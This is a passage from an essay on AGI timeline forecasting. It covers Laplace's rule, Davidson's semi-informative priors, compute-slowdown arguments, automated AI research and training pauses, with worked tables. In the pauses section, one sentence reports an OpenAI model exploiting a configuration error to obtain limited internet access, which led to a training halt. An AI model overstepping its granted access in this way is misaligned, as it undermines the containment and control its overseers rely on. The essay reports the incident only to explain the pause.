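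Doubt also grows in an ordinary search, but ruling out places to look has a larger effect. Finding the first drawer empty makes it less likely that the object is in the desk, which by itself would lower the chance of finding it in the next drawer from 10% to 9.7%. But only seven drawers are left instead of eight, and that raises the chance to 11.1%.

The professor is choosing between two constant chances, one in eight and zero. A forecaster may want to consider many more. Branwen's notes to Falk and colleagues quote a version of the problem that does this, from Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Muehlhauser and Salamon imagine that a coin toss has decided each year whether AI arrives, starting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Nobody knows how the coin is weighted. If it came up "AI" 10% of the time, 56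 failures in a row would have had a probability of only 0.3%. With a 1% coin, the same run would have had a probability of 57%. The failures are therefore strong evidence against a high yearly chance, but they do little to distinguish an expected wait of 200 years from one of two million.

A mixture of constant yearly chances always gives a falling one, whatever values and weights the forecaster chooses. Let m be the weighted average of the possible values, which is her chance for this year, and let V be their variance, the weighted average of their squared distances from m. If the true value is p, the probability of a failed year is 1 − p, so a failure multiplies the weight of that value by (1 − p)/(1 − m). Averaging again with the new weights gives

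chance for next year = m − V / (1 − m)

The variance is zero only when she is sure of the value. Otherwise every failure lowers her chance for the following year, and the wider the spread of values she is considering, the larger the drop. The forecaster who gave equal odds to yearly chances of 30% and 2% had an average of 16% and a variance of 0.0196. One failure lowers that average to 13.7%. After many failures it approaches 2%, the lowest value she considered, but never falls below it.

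Such a forecast can't have a later peak either. The survival probability and the yearly chance both keep shrinking, so their product, the density, shrinks too. The most likely single year for AGI is therefore always the next one.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. His answer treats every possible daily chance, from zero to one, as equally likely at the outset. Applied to AGI, this means that the yearly chance p could be anything from 0% to 100%. The probability of n failed years is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over that range:

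∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp, from p = 0 to 1, = 1 / (n + 1)

By the same formula, the probability of n + 1 failed years is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next year fails if the first n have, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of AGI in the next year is what remains:

1 / (n + 2)

If 2026 ends without AGI, the years from 1956 to 2026 count as 71 failures, and the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/73, or about 1.4%. The probability of another k failures is 72/(72 + k), which falls to one half at k = 72, so the median arrival date is the end of 2098. Each further year without AGI adds one year to the median wait and so moves the median date two years later, compared with one year in a memoryless forecast.

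Laplace's rule gives absurd results for the early years of AI. Someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, as Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The ten-year figure also depends on the unit of time used. It would be 99% counting in months and 83% counting in two-year periods. Later failures don't fully correct the optimistic start. At the end of 2020, the rule still gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

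### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson also assumes a constant, unknown chance but starts with a much lower estimate of it. He defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone isolated since 1956 who hears each year only how much effort went into AI and that AGI has not arrived, and asks what she would reasonably believe. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, a starting forecast that can be updated with more detailed evidence.

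Laplace's formula, 1/(n + 2), is the share of successes one would get by adding one imagined success and one imagined failure to the n real failures. Davidson lets both imagined numbers vary. His first-trial probability is the chance of AGI at the very first attempt. Call it 1/N, and let v be the number of imagined, or virtual, successes. The forecaster then starts with v successes in v × N imagined attempts. After n real failures, her chance for the next attempt is

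v / (v × N + n) = 1 / (N + n/v)

With one virtual success, this is 1/(1/p + n), where p is now the first-trial probability. Laplace's rule is the case where p is one half. Davidson's central estimate of p is 1/300, and 71 failures reduce the probability to 1/371, or 0.27%. The table compares several values of p, all with one virtual success and a 1956 start. The last column is from Davidson's report, and the middle two apply his formula to the years since.

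| First-trial probability | Chance for 2027 after 71 failures | Median remaining wait (years) | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 72 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 0.8% | 120 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 170 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 370 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 1,070 | 1.5% |

Failure has cut Laplace's original 50% to about a thirty-sixth of that, but it has cut the 1/300 by only a fifth. Someone who started at 1/300 in 1956 would have seen an 81% chance of 71 years without AGI, so the failure should not surprise her much. This is why Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence that it remains far off. Within his model, a forecaster who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have expected, before AI research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

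The same goes for the possibility that AGI can never be built. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave that possibility a 10% chance. If her first-trial probability, assuming AGI is possible, was 1/300, 71 failures raise the 10% to only about 12%. If she used Laplace's one half instead, they raise it to 89%, because AGI should have arrived long ago if it was possible.

The number of virtual successes controls how firmly the forecaster holds her first estimate. If she starts with a yearly chance of 1/100, a hundred years of failure lower it to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1100 with 0.1. Davidson finds the results for ten and 0.1 unreasonable. If the yearly chance really is 1%, a hundred failures in a row have a probability of about 37%, so they should lower her estimate somewhat, but not by a factor of eleven. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and within that range the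 choice changes his figures for 2036 by less than three percentage points.

The first-trial probability matters far more, and he has to estimate it from loose comparisons. He thinks the most relevant comparison is with ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was openly trying to build. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. From these he takes 1/50 as an optimistic estimate and 1/300 as a conservative one that allows for the failures missing from such a list. He also compares AGI with technological developments that changed society, and argues that if history contains only two on the scale of AGI, the yearly chance of AGI should be below 1/130. Famous mathematical conjectures have had about a 1/170 chance of being settled each year, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. His final range is 1/1000 to 1/100, and he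 calls all the arguments behind it fairly weak.

### Counting researchers and compute

The start date determines how many failures there have been. Davidson mostly uses 1956, but one could start in 2000, around the time when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, that raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, lowers the chance to 0.22%, but it treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the nearly seven thousand years before 1956 count as 139 to 220 attempts, and the chance by 2036 is 4% to 5%.

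Davidson also tries counting an attempt as each 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI, rather than as a calendar year. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year for two decades, while the number of researchers in all American research and development had grown by about 4%. By this measure, AI gets about two and a half times as many attempts a year as a typical field. In a third version, an attempt is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation, or compute, used to develop an AI system. His results for AGI by 2036, again as of the end of 2020, are as follows.

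| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Part of the rise in the central compute figure comes from giving half the weight to a later start date. The rest comes from how quickly Davidson expected compute to grow. He averaged two assumptions about what the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost, $100 million and $100 billion.

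When attempts are counted by compute, what a forecaster learns from a year without AGI depends on how much the largest training run grew. Each doubling counts as about 70 attempts, so a year of tenfold growth contains more than 230 failures. A year in which nobody trains a larger system contains none, and the forecaster learns nothing from it. The yearly chance of AGI can also rise, because a faster pace of attempts can outweigh the falling chance that each one succeeds. When compute growth slows, the yearly chance falls.

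To reach an overall estimate, Davidson gives 30% weight to each of the three versions and 10% to AGI being impossible, then adjusts these weights for the failures so far. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with plausible inputs giving anything from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published an illustrated summary of this work, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022). The summary mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the chance of AGI by 2036 when years count as attempts.

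### Objections to a constant chance

Nobody could have built AGI in 1956, so it seems wrong to assume a constant yearly chance from then on. AGI probably takes several steps, and until most of them are complete, the chance of finishing in any given year is close to zero. Davidson tested this with models in which researchers must complete the steps in order, each with its own unknown difficulty. The yearly chance in these models starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, it is within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler model, because by then the forecaster can't rule out that only one step is left.

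Davidson's reply works for someone who has no idea how many steps remain. A forecaster who thinks she knows, for example because she believes current systems lack two particular abilities, needs a model that includes those steps. Davidson also admits that he tried only a few models of this kind, and that others might differ more.

A more serious limitation is that the method ignores what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. AI has improved so much since then that the same omission may now make them too low. Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast implies a yearly chance of about 11% up to January 2029, around forty times the 0.27% that the method gives after 71 failures if the starting chance is 1/300. The two forecasters define AGI similarly and both knew it hadn't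 arrived, so almost all of the gap must come from other evidence, such as the pace of recent progress, and from how they interpret it.

The choice of comparisons is also open to dispute. Epoch AI stresses that it greatly affects the conclusions, and Davidson says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Lowering the first-trial probability from 1/300 to 1/900 reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 1.6%, while raising it to 1/100 increases that chance to 8.9%. Davidson also accepts that the comparisons are too rough to reflect a small change in the definition of AGI. Someone forecasting a slightly easier version would probably choose the same 1/300.

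### Which model suits AI research

The desk model suits a forecaster who has a reason to expect a deadline. The person in jchan's post, whose expectations change abruptly if 2050 comes without AGI, has this kind of forecast. The passage of time alone doesn't justify such a forecast, because researchers are no closer to running out of years when 2027 ends. The forecaster needs to believe that researchers are working through something limited, such as a range of possible compute requirements.

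Rough biological comparisons offer such a range. Davidson cites estimates that running a human brain for two weeks would take about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and that repeating the computation in all animal nervous systems throughout evolution would take about 10⁴¹. He uses these figures to choose start dates and first-trial probabilities, but a forecaster could also treat the twenty orders of magnitude between them as twenty drawers. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI needs an amount of computation in that range, and every order of magnitude is equally likely, the first drawer has a 4% chance of containing AGI. If the first ten drawers are empty, the next has a 6.7% chance, and the chance that AGI is in any of the remaining drawers is 67%. Davidson's model can't represent this view, because it has no point by which AGI will probably have arrived.

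Assuming a constant but unknown chance of success suits discoveries that nobody knows how to look for. If AGI needs an idea that no one has had, researchers have no list of candidates to work through, and years of failure suggest only that such ideas are rare. Researchers also repeat some of their work, as in the professor's search, because they return to old methods when they have better computers. Neural networks, for example, went out of fashion more than once before they became the basis of current AI.

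Many forecasters will want both models, like the person who answered jchan by separating ordinary progress in deep learning from a breakthrough that might come at any time. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to ordinary progress reaching AGI in 2027–2036, spread evenly over the ten years. She gives the other 40% to a breakthrough with a constant but unknown yearly chance, which she first estimates at 1/50, with one virtual success. Her chance of AGI is 6.8% for 2027 and, after nine years without AGI, 16.5% for 2036. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2036 either, her chance for 2037 drops to 1.7%, because only the breakthrough is left and ten failures have lowered her estimate of its yearly chance.

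## Why the yearly chance may peak and then fall: compute, money and pauses

In the previous section's desk analogy, each drawer is an order of magnitude of compute. Researchers can open the drawers only as fast as they can build and pay for bigger computers. Compute has grown unusually fast since about 2020, and several writers doubt that this pace can continue past the end of the decade. If they are right, the yearly chance of AGI is high now and will drop when the growth of compute slows.

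### "This decade or bust"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the argument in an addendum to *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays about AGI. He had once distrusted early dates because they singled out the present decade, which seemed like the common mistake of thinking one's own time is special. He thought that someone who didn't know what AGI would take should spread their probability over many decades. He changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty should be spread over orders of magnitude of "effective compute" rather than over years. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it, so an algorithm that gets the same result with half the computation doubles effective compute.

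He estimated that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors that made computers cheaper for half a century, delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade at its best. He expected about five in the four years to the end of 2027 and more than ten over the whole decade. A forecaster who gives every order of magnitude the same probability should therefore give this decade several times the probability of an ordinary one.

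Aschenbrenner thinks most of these gains can be had only once. A million dollars once seemed an outrageous amount to spend on a single model, but he expected computing clusters to cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion by the end of the decade. After that, spending can grow little faster than the economy, which grows about 2% a year. AI chips have improved faster than Moore's law because designers specialised them for AI, which they can do only once. Algorithms have improved because money and talent poured into research, but at some point most of the talented people will already be working on AI. He calls algorithms the least predictable of the three. He concludes that if the scale-up doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, AGI may be a long way off.

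The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made the same argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (June 2025). He wrote that the compute used to train the best systems had been growing more than fourfold a year, and that limits on chips, power and the share of national income spent on training would keep this from continuing past 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, where the easy discoveries would also be gone, "so the yearly probability of AGI craters". He also used the word "bust", which he admitted was only a catchy way of saying that each later year would have a lower probability.

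His other forecasts don't fit well with this. In the same essay he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work. If that is roughly what he means by AGI, a 2032 median is compatible with a collapse in the yearly chance after 2030 only if he puts the chance of AGI before 2031 at close to half. But he also wrote that he found it hard to see how such learning could arrive within the next few years.

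### The argument in numbers

An invented forecast shows what the argument implies. At the start of 2027, a forecaster is sure that AGI needs a training run somewhere between the size of today's largest and 12 orders of magnitude beyond it. She considers every order of magnitude equally likely, and she assumes that AGI arrives as soon as someone trains a large enough system. She expects the largest run to grow by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year through 2030, which is a factor of four, and by 0.2 a year afterwards, a factor of about 1.6. Then

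yearly chance = growth during the year / orders of magnitude not yet tried

The chance for 2027 is 0.6/12, or 5%. Three such years use up 1.8 orders of magnitude, so the chance for 2030 is 0.6/10.2, or 5.9%. For 2031 it is 0.2/9.6, or 2.1%. By the end of 2030 she has assigned 20% of her probability. At 1.67 points a year, the next 30 points take 18 years, so her median is the end of 2048.

Her forecast, plotted by date, gives 5 percentage points to each of four years, followed by a low, flat tail until 2078. Those four most likely years all fall before 2031, although 80% of the probability lies after them. Aschenbrenner accepts this consequence. He writes that people can reasonably disagree about the median, depending on how hard they think AGI is, but that the most likely year should fall somewhere around the late 2020s.

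After its drop, the yearly chance slowly climbs again, as in the desk search, and returns to 5.9% in 2062. If she reaches 2031 without AGI, four years of waiting move her median six years later, from the end of 2048 to the end of 2054, rather than by decades. The table shows that changing her beliefs about how much compute AGI needs makes a much bigger difference. In its last row, she gives 50% to the 2.4 orders of magnitude that researchers will cover by the end of 2030 and spreads the other 50% over the remaining 9.6.

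| Where the required compute may lie | Chance in 2027 | Chance in 2030 | Chance in 2031 | Median, as of 2027 | Median if 2031 begins without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 12 orders of magnitude | 5% | 5.9% | 2.1% | End of 2048 | End of 2054 |
| Evenly over 6 | 10% | 14% | 5.6% | End of 2033 | End of 2039 |
| Evenly over 4 | 15% | 27% | 12.5% | Spring 2030 | End of 2034 |
| Half in the next 2.4, half in the 9.6 after | 12.5% | 20% | 2.1% | End of 2030 | End of 2054 |

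In every row, the yearly chance of AGI falls by more than half between 2030 and 2031. But someone who thinks AGI needs at most four more orders of magnitude of compute still gives it a one in eight chance in 2031, which is too high to call a bust, and someone who spreads her probability over twelve orders of magnitude never thought AGI very likely this decade. "This decade or bust" fits only the last forecaster's view, and only her median jumps, by 24 years. She must believe both that compute growth will slow and that today's methods are probably either close to AGI or very far from it. Aschenbrenner and Patel argue mainly for the slowdown.

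### Whether progress follows compute

The model assumes that more compute brings AGI nearer. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker examined a version of this assumption in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They used the time horizon, a measure developed by the research organisation METR. It is the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

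Their theory has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The algorithms, in turn, improve at a rate set by how much compute researchers have for experiments, and new ideas may get harder to find as they go. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady exponential rates, the theory implies that one growth rate is proportional to the other:

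future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, because algorithms then improve more slowly too. To check part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose with compute along a nearly straight line, with a similar slope in both families. The researchers don't regard the test as decisive, because the line flattened somewhat for the largest models and the test covered only two families.

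They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On those projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require falls in the slow years. So a compute slowdown should delay AGI more under a demanding definition than under an easy one.

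Recent progress gives some reason to doubt that the link is so tight. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without such training improved by only 6 points a year. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year on average since 2020, and its growth didn't speed up by a similar factor when reasoning models appeared. A new training method therefore appears to have produced a speedup that the formula attributes only to compute.

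Ord thinks this source of progress will also diminish. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), he estimated that developers could expand reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, about tenfold before it used as much compute as the earlier stage of training. He thought they could probably afford another tenfold increase after that. He therefore expected only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He added that reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that because benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks, they overstate the improvement on other tasks.

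Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes part of Ord's case. Ord had argued that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute to answer. Epoch AI replied that such estimates rest on little data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. The index was still climbing at its usual pace in November 2026, but this doesn't settle the dispute because Ord had predicted trouble from 2027 on.

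### Chips, power and money

Compute has been growing unusually fast. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year, faster than mobile phones, which doubled each year at their peak in the 1980s, or human genome sequencing, which grew 3.3-fold a year between 2008 and 2015.

It is harder to say how long compute growth can last. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that current trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can feasibly continue to 2030. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, also from Epoch AI, predicts that growth will slow soon, partly because bigger projects take longer to complete. The two are compatible, since the first is about what is possible and the second is about what investors are likely to do. When the next step costs hundreds of billions of dollars and may not pay off, investors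 will prefer to build a little and see what it earns before deciding whether to build more.

Three growth rates on the November dashboard suggest how a slowdown would unfold. Compute for the largest language models grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by 0.40, and the performance a dollar buys by 0.17. Training compute can grow faster than chip production for a while because leading companies take a larger share of the world's chips and use them for longer on each model. Once they can't increase either any further, growth in training compute has to slow towards 0.40. Once total spending on chips also levels off, it falls towards 0.17. The invented model's 0.6 and 0.2 are close to the highest and lowest of these rates.

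Both ways of outgrowing chip production have limits that developers could reach within several years. Training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year, but runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and Epoch AI expects the leading developers to reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

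After that, keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the world's investment in AI chips and data centres every year. That investment was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

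AI companies' revenue and spending have so far kept growing. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year to an annual rate of over $40 billion by August. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Revenue on this scale makes a sudden stop in spending less likely in the next year or two. Gigawatt-scale data centres also take about two years to build, so much of the capacity that will open by 2028 is already planned or under construction. Meta expects to have a site by January 2028 with more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest.

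Revenue could perhaps keep spending on its present course beyond 2030 if AI transforms the economy first. But the yearly chance for 2031 applies only if AGI hasn't arrived by then, and in most scenarios where AI has already transformed the economy, AGI has arrived. That leaves the case where AI earns trillions while falling short of AGI, which is possible but less likely than present revenue growth suggests.

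"Craters" is too strong a word for the drop, however. Epoch AI rejects the idea of a "wall" in 2029. Suppose the computing power added by new chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and then spending on chips stops growing. If each year's chips still provide 49% more computing power per dollar than the previous year's, and the old chips keep running, total compute would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third.

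In a more gradual version of the invented forecast, the largest run grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year through 2028, by 0.4 from 2029 to 2032 and by 0.2 after that. The yearly chance is then 5.3% in 2028, 3.7% in 2029, 4.2% in 2032 and 2.2% in 2033. The median stays at the end of 2048, because the largest run reaches the same size by the end of 2032 in both versions. The evidence on money and chips supports a decline spread over several years around 2030 better than it supports a sudden drop at the end of a single year.

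### AI that does AI research

Slower growth in compute matters less if algorithms improve faster, which is most likely to happen if AI systems do the research. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms already add about 0.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. The next table adds that to the original 0.6 a year from hardware and spreads the forecaster's probability over 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Hardware growth still falls to 0.2 a year in 2031. The rows differ in how fast algorithms improve.

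| Progress in algorithms | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows in proportion to compute from 2031 | 10% | 11% | 13% | 4.8% |
| Stays at 0.5 a year | 10% | 11% | 13% | 9.2% |
| AI triples it to 1.5 a year from 2029 | 10% | 21% | 27% | 30% |

The top row shows what Whitfill and colleagues' theory implies. In the middle row, the drop shrinks to about a quarter. The bottom row has no drop, because automated research takes over just before the compute slowdown begins.

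Whether the bottom row is realistic depends partly on the definition of AGI. Aschenbrenner predicts that automated researchers could make ten years of algorithmic progress in one. But he defines AGI as a system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher, so in his account most of the acceleration comes after AGI and can't do much to bring it about. The acceleration can raise the yearly chance of AGI only if systems short of AGI speed up research a great deal.

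In a comment on Patel's essay, Kokotajlo wrote that their forecasts differed mainly over when AI would be able to learn on the job. He gave even odds that it could by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's date. He expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first. Research would then speed up so much that an invention that seems likely to take until 2032 would arrive before the end of the year in which AI reached that level.

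The main objection is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that compute is the only bottleneck, which rules out an acceleration by software alone. In an appendix they let research labour count too:

growth of algorithms ∝ (1 − α) × growth of experimental compute + α × growth of research labour

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour. If labour and compute have equal weight and compute growth falls from 0.6 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, labour has to grow by an extra 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 2.5, to keep algorithms improving at the old rate. The supply of human researchers can't grow that fast for long, but the supply of AI researchers might, though running them also takes chips. The formula also assumes that more labour can always make up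 for less compute, which critics of a software-driven acceleration deny.

The objection depends partly on whether discoveries made on small models carry over to large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* treats this as a crux of the debate. If they do, a million automated researchers can test each idea with little compute. But if the most valuable ideas show their benefits only in enormous training runs, the researchers will have to wait for computers.

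Outsiders have little evidence of how much AI speeds up research at AI companies. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The website Globaia reports that the assessment rests on a subjective estimate for a single company, and that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic also announced a trial rule in November that keeps each new frontier model away from research on improving its successors for 14 days. The rule suggests that Anthropic's models contribute something to that research, since the company would otherwise have little reason to impose it.

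Automated research makes the years around 2030 harder to forecast. It is most likely to sustain the yearly chance in worlds where AGI was already close, and in those worlds AGI will probably have arrived by 2032. If it hasn't, a forecaster will have reason to think that the acceleration was weak, and the slower rows of the table will fit better.

### Pauses and supply shocks

A deliberate halt can lower the yearly chance temporarily, whereas limits on money and chips lower it and keep it low. Halts are therefore the only cause in this section that can split a forecast into two peaks. Suppose that, in the original compute-only forecast, governments forbid larger training runs throughout 2028 and 2029.

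| Yearly chance | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 5% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Halt, then growth resumes where it stopped | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| Halt, then immediate catch-up | 5% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

If growth resumes where it stopped, the yearly chances after 2027 all move two years later. If companies keep buying chips during the halt, they can catch up afterwards, and the chance for 2030 combines the chances of three years. The table exaggerates this recovery, because catching up requires a training run about 60 times larger than any before it, and engineers would probably take a few years to work up to that size.

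A forecaster can't know in 2027 that a halt is coming, which weakens both effects. If she gives it a 30% chance and expects full catch-up, her yearly chance dips to 3.7% in 2028 and 3.8% in 2029, rises to 9.1% in 2030 and then drops to 2.1%. If she also doesn't know when a halt would begin, the dips and recoveries for different starting years overlap and largely cancel out. A forecast made in advance will therefore seldom show a clear gap, even if one later occurs, but her forecast should show it once a halt is under way.

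The pauses of 2026 were far too short to noticeably change a yearly forecast. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), after a pause of 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would put off the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research continues and makes up for some of the lost time, and that Amodei will extend the delay if security isn't good enough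 by January. Even if every developer in the world had stopped for six weeks, that year's chance in the invented forecast would have fallen by only about 0.6 percentage points.

The companies didn't all stop, and the yearly chance of AGI depends on whichever gets there first. If the runner-up is three months behind, a year-long pause by the leader delays AGI by about three months. This is why the companies ask for rules that bind everyone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, after Amodei's first essay on the subject. Days later, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and President Trump's opposition as obstacles.

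In his second essay, also of 30 November, Amodei asks Congress for more. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. If a company that produces a new model every six months made no progress during the wait, its overall progress would slow by a quarter to a third. The real slowdown would be smaller, since people and older models would keep working. The rule would most affect automated research, which might otherwise keep the yearly chance up when compute growth slows. It would therefore lower the yearly chance in the early years of a forecast, when it is high, without creating a later peak.

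OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal on the same day. They would limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence and require safeguards to be proven before each new threshold. Because the limit concerns systems beyond human level, it would mostly take effect after AGI and hardly change when AGI arrives.

By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. A long, binding halt remains possible, especially after a serious accident, but nothing adopted so far comes close to one. A halt would probably come when AI looks dangerous, and so perhaps when AGI is close. In that case the yearly chance would be high just before the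 halt, fall further during it than the table shows, and be high again afterward. A permanent halt would instead move the probability to "never".

Chips pile up during a ban on large training runs. But if a war over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made, destroyed the factories, there would be no stockpile to draw on when production restarted. The middle row of the table, a delay without a surge, would then be the better guide, and the delay would last as long as rebuilding took. Smaller shocks may have little effect. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the building of AI data centres, though its *Our latest work* notes that the crisis could slow their expansion and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

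## Whether a missing breakthrough creates a second peak

A slowdown in compute can make the yearly chance of AGI fall, but it would not make the chance rise again years later. People who expect two separate peaks usually base their argument on research ideas rather than compute. They think present methods will either reach AGI within a few years, which would produce the early peak, or turn out to lack something important that researchers will need much longer to find, which would produce the later one. The yearly chance would be low between the peaks because the old methods would have failed and nothing would have replaced them yet.

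It is reasonable to suspect that AGI needs a breakthrough that hasn't happened yet. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, one of the 14 mistakes Ord often sees people make about AGI dates is to assume that AI research is just hill-climbing, a series of small steps up from whatever already works. But this suspicion can create a later peak in a forecast only if the forecaster has some idea when the breakthrough will come.

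### How far apart the two scenarios must be

Suppose a forecaster gives each scenario a 50% chance, and the dates within each follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. The combined forecast has two peaks only if the centres of the two curves are more than two standard deviations apart.

This is because a bell curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its centre and upward beyond that. (At a distance of z standard deviations, its second derivative has the same sign as z² − 1.) The point halfway between the two centres is equally far from both. If that distance is more than one standard deviation, both curves bend upward there, so their sum has a dip. If it is less, both bend downward there and the sum has a single hump.

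If the early scenario is centred on 2030 and the late one on 2045, the forecast has two peaks only if the standard deviation is under 7.5 years. The forecaster would then be claiming a two-in-three chance of predicting, to within 7.5 years either way, when someone will have an idea that nobody has had yet. If she uses a standard deviation of ten years instead, her forecast has one broad peak in the middle of 2037, in what was supposed to be the quiet period.

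Just above the threshold, the dip is shallow. With centres three standard deviations apart, the density halfway between them is still 64% of its height at the peaks. A second peak is less likely to form when the scenarios have unequal probabilities. At that distance, the less likely scenario needs at least 19% of the probability to have its own peak.

A second peak forms more easily when the early scenario is narrow. If the two scenarios are equally likely, and the early curve is centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of two years while the late one is centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten, the combined probability density for AGI's arrival is about 10 percentage points a year in 2030, 0.9 in 2036 and 2 in 2050. The second peak is then about a fifth as high as the first.

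### A breakthrough that could come in any year

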